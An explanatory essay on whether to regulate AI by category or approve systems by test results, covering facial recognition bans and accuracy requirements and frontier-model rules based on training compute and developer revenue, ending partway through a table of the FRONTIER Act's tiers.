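# Regulating a whole AI technology or approving each system by its test results

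## What the rule covers and what the test measures

Governments can regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) technology with one rule for all products of that kind, or they can judge each product separately and allow those that do well enough on a test. State and local governments in the United States have done both with facial recognition, software that compares photographs of faces to work out who someone is. With a few narrow exceptions, the City and County of San Francisco (2019) made it unlawful for any city department, including the police, to obtain or use the technology, however accurate the software is. The Virginia General Assembly's *SB741* (2022) allowed police to use facial recognition software only if it had reached at least 98 percent true positives (correct matches between photos of the same person) in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the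 US government's measurement laboratory. That requirement lapsed on 1 July 2026, according to the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026).

San Francisco's ordinance is a category rule, which applies to every system of a named kind whatever its test results. Virginia's law used system-by-system approval. Many American jurisdictions have had to choose between these approaches or combine them. In its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), the Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell security equipment, counted 13 states and 23 local governments with laws specifically on facial recognition. Lawmakers now face the same choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

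### Three choices in every rule

Arguments about these laws often get confused because people treat three separate choices as one. Lawmakers have to decide what to regulate, what fact brings someone under the rule, and what happens to them as a result.

A law can regulate a technology, as San Francisco's does. It can also regulate particular uses of one. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a model policy for the state's police agencies, lets officers run searches when investigating listed crimes such as human trafficking, stalking or importing fentanyl. It forbids live identification and contains no accuracy score. A law can also regulate individual systems, down to the software version. The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) had separate entries for two releases from the developer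 Idemia. Or a law can regulate companies, as US banking law does by putting banks with $250 billion or more in assets under heavier supervision.

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a system or a company under it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by California's governor, sorts the possible triggers for AI models into four kinds: properties of the developer (such as number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, and its impact once people use it. The report adds that a company can estimate its costs before it starts building, but nobody can test a model until it exists or count its users until after release. A rule about how developers choose their training data therefore can't sensibly use the number of users as its trigger.

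Most AI-specific triggers so far have used training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that computers carry out while a model learns from data. Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

A trigger, such as a training compute threshold, determines when a duty applies to a model's developer. A model that crosses the threshold may still be harmless. The pass mark in a system-by-system rule is instead the test result a system must reach to get approval.

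The consequence may be a ban, a licence (an approval required before anyone may release or use the system), an audit or a duty to disclose information. Some rules fall between these categories. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now forbids campus police departments to buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it, so only the legislature can lift the ban.

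Four real rules fit the scheme like this:

| Rule | What it regulates | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, since 2019 | A technology in the hands of city departments | The software identifies or verifies people by their faces | Ban |
| Maryland's model policy, 2024 | Police uses of the technology | The purpose of the search | Listed uses allowed, with training, yearly audits and published reports |
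| Virginia, 2022 to July 2026 | Single algorithms | A police agency wants to use one | Licence, with a pass mark of 98 percent true positives |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties to test the model, manage its risks and report incidents |

Lawmakers could change any one cell without changing the others. San Francisco could have kept its definition of the technology but required public reports instead of imposing a ban. Someone who dislikes the ordinance may therefore accept treating facial recognition as one category and only think the ban too harsh. Likewise, someone who thinks 10^25 FLOP is a poor threshold for a ban might think it a good one for a reporting requirement.

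### Rules that catch too much or too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do none of the harm it is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Nearly every rule is both. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver considered a rule that forbids anyone to fly a commercial airliner after turning sixty. It grounds healthy pilots of sixty-one and lets some unfit pilots of fifty keep flying. Regulators could instead ban any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. That wording fits the purpose exactly, but pilots couldn't predict how an inspector would apply it, and two inspectors might well disagree. Regulators could also write a long formula based on age and medical readings, which would fit the purpose better than the age limit but cost much more to draw up and apply. Diver concluded that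 regulators trade clear meaning, ease of use and fit with the purpose against each other, and that no single degree of precision is right for all rules.

AI laws have the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues point out that frontier AI rules that applied only to firms with a large staff could miss DeepSeek, the small Chinese company behind some very influential models, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also have fairly small staffs. The same rules might cover a large, established company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Lawmakers can narrow a category by writing exceptions. Maryland's legal definition of facial recognition, for instance, excludes software that only unlocks a device.

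Whether a rule covers too much depends on which harm it is meant to prevent, and I think this explains most of the disagreement over facial recognition.

A ban on all facial recognition is over-inclusive if the worry is that police will arrest the wrong person, because it also bans software that rarely makes mistakes. But if people worry that police will be able to follow anybody through a city, an accuracy requirement is under-inclusive, because very accurate software does that best. People who agree on a system's error rates can therefore still disagree about the rule if they are worried about different harms.

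### Prescribing a design, a result or a process

Legal scholars also sort rules by what the regulated party has to do. A design rule prescribes the means, as when a building code specifies the material and thickness of a fire wall. A performance rule prescribes only the result, so the builder may use any wall that holds back a fire for one hour. In *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead explain that performance rules are attractive because firms can look for cheaper or better ways to reach the same result. A performance rule works only if the regulator can measure the result that matters, or something close to it.

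A management rule requires a firm to study its own risks, write a plan, follow it and keep records that an inspector can check, but it doesn't prescribe a method or a result. Food safety law is the usual example. In many countries, meat processors must identify and monitor the points where contamination could enter. Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), argued that the choice of rule should depend on how well the regulator can measure results and how alike the regulated firms are. Performance rules make sense where results are measurable. Where they aren't, but the firms are much alike, the regulator can find one good method and prescribe it to all. Management rules suit the remaining cases, in which the regulator can neither measure the result nor name one method that would suit every firm.

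Virginia's 98 percent requirement was a performance rule. The training, audits and yearly reports in Maryland's policy are closer to management rules, as are the EU's duties for developers of the largest models. A flat ban doesn't fit the classification because it leaves no permitted activity to design, measure or manage. This helps explain why the case for testing differs between fields. NIST has standard ways to measure errors in face matching, but Bommasani and colleagues, writing about frontier models in June 2025, considered it an open question which risk evaluations were trustworthy enough to base a rule on.

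### What a face recognition score measures

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a template, a numerical summary of the face, and compares templates to produce a similarity score. One-to-one matching compares two photographs, such as one taken at a passport gate and the one in the traveller's passport. One-to-many matching compares one photograph with a whole database, or gallery, as when police check a still from a security camera against a collection of mugshots.

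The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that the software wrongly matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that it fails to match. For one-to-many searches, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them.

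The error rates of face recognition software depend on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. In an invented example, a tester gives the software 1,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 1,000 pairs of photos of different people, and the software scores each pair from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 70, it misses 20 of the same-person pairs and wrongly matches 5 of the others, so the false non-match rate is 2 percent and the false match rate is 0.5 percent. When the tester raises the threshold to 80, the software wrongly matches only 1 pair but misses 60, so the false match rate falls to 0.1 percent and the false non-match rate rises to 6 percent. The same software would therefore meet a pass mark of 98 percent true positives at a threshold of 70 and fail it at 80.

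That pass mark limits only missed matches, because the true positive rate is 100 percent minus the miss rate. Virginia's legislators set no figure for false matches, but they did require minimal variation in performance across demographic groups.

The operator can usually change the threshold, and the right setting depends on the job. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a person who was refused a visa and reapplies under another name. A miss helps that applicant and harms the country. A false match in live surveillance can get an innocent person thrown out of a shop or detained. For automated jobs like aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare, NIST recommends looking at accuracy with a threshold in place. For police investigations it recommends accuracy with no threshold, because the software lists the most similar faces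 and a human reviewer judges them. A search for someone who isn't in the gallery will therefore still return a list, made up entirely of the wrong people.

Similarity thresholds don't carry over between products. One developer scores similarity from 0 to 1 and another from 300 to 10,000, and the scale can change between versions. NIST also warns that a score is not the probability that two photos match. A law that required "a threshold of 0.9" would mean something different for each vendor.

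One-to-many matching is harder than one-to-one matching because every face in the gallery is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is one in a million and the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a false match about 0.1 percent of the time with 1,000 faces and about 63 percent of the time with one million. These figures are rough, since some algorithms don't behave so simply, but they illustrate why a good one-to-one result may be a poor guide to how well a system searches a large database.

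Error rates can also differ between groups at the same threshold, and a system normally uses one threshold for everybody because it can't adjust to whoever is in the photo. In an example from NIST's one-to-many results, the false positive identification rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. Part of the gap comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. The larger group offered more chances of a false match, but it was only a little over three times the size of the other. Most of the rest of the gap must come from the algorithm's weaker ability to tell one East Asian woman from another.

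### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of category rules and supporters of testing disagree on four main points, including whether test scores predict harm. NIST measures how software sorts photographs, but the harm happens later, when an officer or a shop guard acts on the result. Supporters of testing think the score captures enough of the danger to be worth requiring. Their opponents think it misses most of the danger, or that the worst harms come from systems that work well.

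They also disagree about whether regulators can administer the rules. Officials need little equipment to apply a definition, though somebody has to settle the borderline cases. Approval by test needs a laboratory, suitable data and staff who can keep up with each new version, and governments have these for some technologies but not for others.

Another dispute is about gaming. A firm can train its software to do well on a known test, or give the tester a different version from the one it sells. Virginia's purchasing officials told police to confirm with the vendor that their algorithm was the one that had met the standard. A company can also game a rule that covers a whole category, by changing its product or paperwork until it no longer fits the definition.

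Both kinds of rule go out of date, but for different reasons. A test result applies to one version of the software, and developers keep issuing new ones. A category based on training compute goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, because models that would once have crossed the threshold now stay below it.

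## The case for restricting facial recognition as a category

The best-known argument for banning facial recognition outright comes from Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they compared the technology to the Trojan horse. They argued that people accept it because it promises to replace their passwords and find missing people, and that governments then gain an unprecedented means of controlling the public.

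Supporters of restricting facial recognition as a category fear that it makes strangers easy to identify. Hundreds of people may see someone walk through a city centre, but any of them would need time, money and some detective work to find out who that person is. Hartzog calls this protection "obscurity" in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*. Facial recognition removes it because a computer can name each face that passes a camera with almost no effort or expense.

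Selinger and Hartzog (2020), in *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, list ways the software differs from fingerprinting, which some people consider equivalent. Cameras can capture faces from far away, in groups and without anyone noticing, and a person who covers their face looks more suspicious than one who wears gloves. The government also already has the photographs. According to Government Accountability Office figures they cite, the FBI could search about 640 million pictures, including driver's licence and passport photos, but held only 145 million fingerprint records. The City of Berkeley (2019), in a proposal for its own ban, argued that police normally have to justify a search for a particular person to get a warrant, and that software that checks everyone skips that step.

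### Why better accuracy may not help

If the harm is that the technology makes people easy to identify, an accuracy requirement like Virginia's can't remove it. Selinger and Hartzog wrote that even perfectly accurate software wouldn't solve most of the problems, and might be more dangerous because people in power would find it irresistible and use it more. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, said that even if the technology became accurate, he didn't want police at his daughters' door because a camera had recorded them at a protest.

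This argument depends partly on a value judgment, that constant identification harms people even when the software identifies everyone correctly. It also depends on a prediction that police will use the software more as it improves. If they do, the number of mistakes can rise even as the error rate falls. In a hypothetical example, police scan 10,000 people a day with software that wrongly flags one in 1,000, so they get 10 false alerts. The developer cuts the error rate to one in 10,000, and because of the improvement, the police start scanning 500,000 people a day. They now get 50 false alerts a day and can record the movements of fifty times as many people.

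Events in Britain fit the prediction. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, announced that the algorithm in its live facial recognition vans had been independently tested and that the ministry had invested £11 million to triple the number of vans. The vans' cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. This is weak evidence that accuracy caused the growth, because the government might have bought more vans even with worse software.

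Accurate software with equal error rates across groups can also lead to unequal treatment if police point it mostly at certain neighbourhoods. According to written testimony to the House Oversight Committee in the US Congress, employers, landlords and police usually run the systems and use them disproportionately on Black, Latino and immigrant communities.

Selinger and Hartzog expect facial recognition to affect even people whom police never stop, because some will stay away from protests or places of worship for fear of ending up on a watchlist. They cite reports that police used the software to find and arrest people who had protested over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died after an injury in Baltimore police custody. Barrett (2020), a lawyer at Georgetown University, argued that this fear could hold back young people's emotional and intellectual development. The Baltimore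 arrests are good evidence that police can use facial recognition against protesters. But Selinger and Hartzog don't estimate how many people stay away as a result, and anyone weighing this harm against the crimes that police solve would need that figure.

### From unlocking phones to scanning crowds

Hartzog and Selinger argue that a ban should cover even harmless uses because they make people tolerate the harmful ones. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, distinguish "chops", intrusions with a significant and immediate risk of harm, from "nicks", whose immediate risk is low or negligible. People now use their faces to unlock phones, board flights and pay for groceries, and few of them feel harmed. But American privacy law often protects only what people reasonably expect to keep private. As people get used to nicks, they expect less privacy, so courts and lawmakers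 find the next intrusion reasonable as well.

Reviewing each use separately won't stop this process, because each one adds too little harm to fail the review. Hartzog and colleagues admit that slippery-slope arguments are often fallacious, but think this one holds because they can identify the mechanism that moves the standard. They recommend prohibiting some tools and practices outright. *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2019) argues that asking for consent wouldn't work either, because nobody can understand the risks well enough to agree to them, and one person's consent doesn't protect everyone else's interest in being hard to identify.

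San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, two years after Apple introduced face unlocking on the iPhone, so a city where people unlock phones with their faces can still refuse to let police scan them. But Hartzog and colleagues describe a slow change in expectations, and two years is too short to rule that out.

Supporters of bans also want lawmakers to act early, before police depend on the systems. Much of the equipment is already in place, and a police force with cameras and a photo database needs only software to start using facial recognition. The UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner predicted in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that the technology would become increasingly integrated into existing camera networks, police body cameras and drones. A council that banned it later would have to find every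 place where officers had switched it on.

Cities have nonetheless removed systems. San Francisco's police ran a 90-day trial of a mugshot search system from January 2019. They turned off access when the trial ended but dismantled the servers only once the ban took effect, Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) reported. San Diego suspended its programme in December 2019 ahead of a new state law, according to a *New York Times* article by the security expert Bruce Schneier, which Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier* post quotes. A legislature can therefore get an installed system removed. Neither case is much evidence about a large national system that thousands of officers use every day.

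### What the bans say

An ordinance in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) makes it "unlawful for any Department to obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or any information from it. The Board defined the technology as an "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by their face. The Board found that the technology's danger to civil rights and civil liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that it would worsen racial injustice.

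A department doesn't violate the ordinance by receiving a result it never asked for, as long as it records this in an annual report. The ban excludes federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can also claim an exemption for investigations and prosecutions if they certify in writing that they need the technology and explain why the rules would obstruct their work.

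The same ordinance doesn't ban other surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and devices that imitate mobile phone masts. A department that wants one of these must write an impact report, go through a public hearing and get the Board's approval for a policy on how it will use the equipment. San Francisco banned facial recognition as a category and required case-by-case approval for nearly all other surveillance technology, based on a policy rather than a test score.

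Other places soon followed. By August 2020, Selinger and Hartzog listed thirteen cities with bans on government use of facial recognition: San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda and Santa Cruz in California, seven in Massachusetts, including Boston, and Portland, Maine. They also listed California, Oregon and New Hampshire, which barred police from using the technology with body cameras. Portland, Oregon, went further that September and banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Congress didn't pass a 2020 bill that would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some funding from states and cities that didn't restrict it.

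Several of these restrictions have since ended or been weakened. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, California's body-camera moratorium was written to last three years from January 2020, so it expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, but in 2022 its council let police use it again to investigate violent crime. Virginia required local police to get the legislature's authorisation from 2021, and a year later replaced that rule with general permission and the pass mark that has now lapsed. Bans are easier to lift than their supporters would like, and legislators come under pressure to lift them when crime rises.

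### San Francisco's phones

San Francisco's definition of facial recognition included "verifying" a person, which a phone does when it compares its owner's face with a stored template. The ordinance prohibited city departments from obtaining, retaining or using the technology, so departments that owned recent iPhones were breaking the law even if no employee ever turned on face unlock.

In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 to amend the ordinance. A department may now have a device with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer installs it as standard, the department needs the device for other essential work and didn't get it for its face recognition, and nobody can delete the feature. The department still must not use the feature. Before buying such a device, officials must state in writing why they are buying it and that it isn't available without face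 recognition. Departments that have these devices must certify every year that they are following the rules, and post the certificate online.

The amendment also limited the ban to city-issued software and devices and protected the city from lawsuits over violations it corrects within 30 days of being notified.

City employees may now carry the phones, but they still may not unlock them by face. Engadget noted that Apple's face unlocking works entirely on the device, whereas the ban was aimed mainly at surveillance. The Board could have dropped the word "verifying" or excluded device unlocking from the definition, as Maryland later did. Instead, it kept the broad category and added conditions. The rule therefore still prohibits a use unrelated to tracking people, though the inconvenience is small because employees can type a passcode.

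Critics of bans see this as a clear case of a definition covering something it shouldn't. It also suggests that such mistakes can be easy to correct, since the Board fixed this one in seven months with one unanimous vote. The correction made the rule more complicated, however. An official once had to check only whether a device contained face recognition, but now someone must also judge why the department wants the device and whether it could buy a different one, which is a small version of case-by-case approval.

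### The United Kingdom's plan

The UK government has decided to write a dedicated law that lets police use facial recognition within limits. Police have so far relied on general legal powers, and campaigners have complained for years that no legislation specifically covers the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, responded to a consultation that closed in February. In it, the government promises a statutory framework for police and other public bodies and an independent oversight body that can enforce standards.

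The Home Office says the law will limit police to "intelligence led" and proportionate use, meaning officers may use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. Independent testers will have to check systems for bias by age, gender and race. If a force breaks the rules, the new watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. A separate code will cover shops and other businesses. The plan relies on testing each system and limiting its use, and doesn't ban the technology as a category.

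William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality and whether the oversight body would have enough resources. Those questions matter because the main limit may be weak. In a city the size of London, an officer can nearly always believe that a wanted person could be nearby. As of mid-November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework.

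British campaigners disagree about what the law should cover. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked for a technology-neutral framework that covers any tool police use to identify, monitor or profile people. This framework would still apply when police switch from recognising people by their faces to recognising them by how they walk. But it would also cover far more tools than facial recognition, so it would be very hard to combine with a flat ban.

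### Objections and replies

Many police officers think a ban would let criminals go free. The Home Office reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year. The arrests are a benefit, although the police might have caught some of these people without the cameras. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the Home Office announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas without them.

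Figures in the same announcement could support Selinger and Hartzog's argument. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching orders or notification rules. Even if the software identified all 86 people correctly, 79 of the stops led to no such arrest. Many readers will think those stops were justified because of who was stopped, but the same method works for any list of people, and accurate identification does not limit who goes on the list.

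A ban also treats the best and worst software alike, so a company that cuts its error rate gains nothing from a city that bans everything. This is a serious drawback for someone who mainly wants to prevent wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine such arrests in the US by March 2026. Selinger and Hartzog wouldn't want to reward better software, since they think improvement makes the technology more dangerous. A single city's ban probably has little effect on companies' incentive to improve, because they have other customers and NIST continues to publish its test results. A national ban would have a larger effect.

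Critics also complain that one term covers very different activities. Smith (2019), in *San Francisco Facial Recognition Ban*, asked why the city had banned something that airports, banks and phones use for security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance* (2026) that critics of workplace monitoring blame facial recognition first, when the debate is about surveillance in general. Schneier makes a related complaint from the other side, as he thinks bans on facial recognition are well intentioned but not enough.

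One reply is to ban the technology only for certain users. EFF, a digital rights group, asks lawmakers to ban government use, and San Francisco's ordinance restricts only the city, as MIT Technology Review pointed out when the ordinance passed. These limits leave phones and banks alone, but private companies can still run searches for the government. Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of faces from the internet and sells searches to police. San Francisco tried to close this gap by also banning the city from using information obtained from the technology. Barrett would ban both commercial and government use.

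Lawmakers can also ban certain uses. California banned facial recognition on body cameras, and the EU bans police from using it for live identification in public, with exceptions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Facial Recognition* (2023) describes work by the law professor Matthew Kugler, who found that people are more comfortable with the government using facial recognition to investigate major crimes than to track who attends political rallies or Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. He suggests that lawmakers could ban uses that make even a substantial minority uncomfortable.

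Hartzog and Selinger answer that if small uses gradually change what people find acceptable, a ban based on today's discomfort will shrink as people become more comfortable. Kugler's results can't settle the matter, because they record opinions at one time and the disagreement is about how opinions will change. Asking the public the same questions every few years, in cities with and without bans, would be a better test.

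## The case for defining frontier AI by training compute and company size

Lawmakers can't easily define a frontier model by what it does, as San Francisco's supervisors could with facial recognition, because the same general-purpose model can draft a letter, find a flaw in a bank's software or explain how a virus spreads. Most have defined frontier models by training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model. Some laws also include a size test for developers, so that the heaviest duties fall on the richest companies.

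*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) appeared when governments had only just begun to write counts of training operations into their rules. Heim and Koessler argued that these counts were the best available way to identify the general-purpose models that regulators should examine, but a bad way to decide what the developers of those models must then do.

### Why count operations

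Heim and Koessler's argument starts with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's training compute to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. As developers increase compute along with data and model size, loss falls quite smoothly, and models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler connect ability to danger in two ways. First, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help criminals as well as engineers. Second, people rely more heavily on a better model, so more goes wrong when it fails.

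Training compute predicts a model's loss well, but loss predicts practical ability less well, and ability is only a rough guide to harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. An official who knew only the operation count could have guessed that the larger model would be better, but not that it would suddenly be able to do arithmetic.

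Heim and Koessler think compute is still the most useful measure, largely for practical reasons. A company can calculate it cheaply from the number of chips it used, their speed and how long they ran. In one of their examples, an Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second at the precision they assume, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The company multiplies that by the number of chips.

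Developers can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a large model while there is still time to prepare for it. Outsiders can check the figure. Performing 10^26 operations in eleven weeks would take nearly 50,000 A100 chips running continuously at full speed. A firm that rents out that many chips can confirm the amount to a regulator without revealing how the customer designed the model.

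Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. At an assumed rent of one dollar per chip per hour, 10^26 operations on A100 chips would cost about $89 million. University laboratories and most start-ups can't spend that much on one model.

Finally, Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade. A developer that uses fewer operations to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker, less dangerous model. They limit this claim to a given design and training method, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. They expected such improvements to gradually weaken the link between any fixed threshold and danger.

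### A filter for deciding what to examine

Heim and Koessler propose the threshold as an "initial filter" and accept that it will misclassify some models, since a harmless model may use a great deal of compute and a dangerous one may use little. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and study the model's risks. The results, including tests of what the model can do, should then determine which safeguards it needs. Regulators could impose some precautions on the basis of compute alone, but only if they could later remove those that proved unnecessary.

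This claim is more modest than saying that models above a certain size are dangerous, and it changes which objections matter. If a model above the threshold is harmless, the next stage should show that. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because nobody is required to examine it.

The two mistakes also have different consequences. If the law covers a harmless model, its developer has to write an unnecessary report, but if it misses a dangerous one, the public may get no warning. This is a reason to set the threshold fairly low when models above it face only reporting and testing. The case for a low threshold weakens if those models face a ban or a long wait for a licence, because covering a harmless model then does much more harm.

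Heim and Koessler agree that direct measures of risk or ability would track danger better than training compute does. They reject these measures for the first stage because nobody can apply them cheaply or early enough. They see more efficient training as a reason to lower the compute threshold over time, since smaller runs will produce capable models. But they think it should rise if models just above it turn out to pose little risk, or if falling costs bring in many small developers whose paperwork would serve no purpose.

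### Estimating the compute of one model

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data it learned from can roughly estimate its training compute. The usual formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that change as it learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs for each parameter on each token. It uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

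Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The model's estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is almost ten times the threshold of 10^25 above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but just under the threshold of 10^26 in American state laws on frontier models. The developer would have extra duties in Europe but not under the American laws, although the model and its dangers are the same in both places.

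The model is also only about 4 percent below the American line, so whether it crosses that line could depend on what the law counts as training. The formula covers pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model with further, more specialised training. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, though it could take up to about 14 percent. An extra 1 percent would keep the example below 10^26, but an extra 14 percent would bring it to about 1.09 × 10^26, above the line.

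Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Scaling laws describe pre-training, and many companies may fine-tune the same model, so counting fine-tuning would mean measuring repeatedly. Lawmakers have mostly counted more than that. A recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the compute that developers use to generate synthetic training data.

### From an executive order to three state laws

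President Biden set the American threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order in October 2023. Companies training models above that threshold had to notify the federal government, report how they protected their model weights (parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025.

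By then a California bill, SB 1047, had used the same number. Its sponsors later added a second condition, that the compute cost at least $100 million, because critics pointed out that falling prices would push a growing number of ordinary models over a fixed threshold. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

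Later laws kept the compute threshold and dropped the most controversial duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described the shift to transparency rules as partly a response to the fight over SB 1047. Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the original bill covered laboratories that spent at least $100 million on training and would have barred them from releasing models that posed certain risks. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, and the state has since amended it to follow California's law more closely. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

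All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

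The laws add a revenue test to define large frontier developers. In California, these are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it protects the weights and how it decides whether to use or release a model.

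Comparisons by two Washington think tanks, the Future of Privacy Forum (*Frontier AI Goes Federal*) and CSIS (*Toward a Federal Framework*), show that the three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
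| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
| Large developers must file ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's legislators originally included an audit requirement too, but dropped it after months of negotiation. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the industry heavily influenced those negotiations. Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

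None of the three laws requires a model to pass a test before release. They use compute and revenue to determine which developers are covered, and the duties are mostly management rules, which require a company to plan for its own risks and follow that plan. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, John Bailey calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument fits well with using compute as a filter, because if nobody yet knows which safeguards work, legislators can at least require the largest developers to publish what they are doing.

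Under the revenue test, however, a laboratory that trains a frontier model with investors' money and sells nothing is a frontier developer but not a large one. It doesn't have to publish a framework, even if it has spent more on training than some competitors that must.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that on 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. The draft used a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations but counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue was more than $50 million. A company without sales would have had no frontier duties, however powerful its models. One such company, Safe Superintelligence, which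 OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It removes the revenue condition from the lowest tier and adds AI spending to the tests for the upper two. The thresholds below come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the duties come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

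| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
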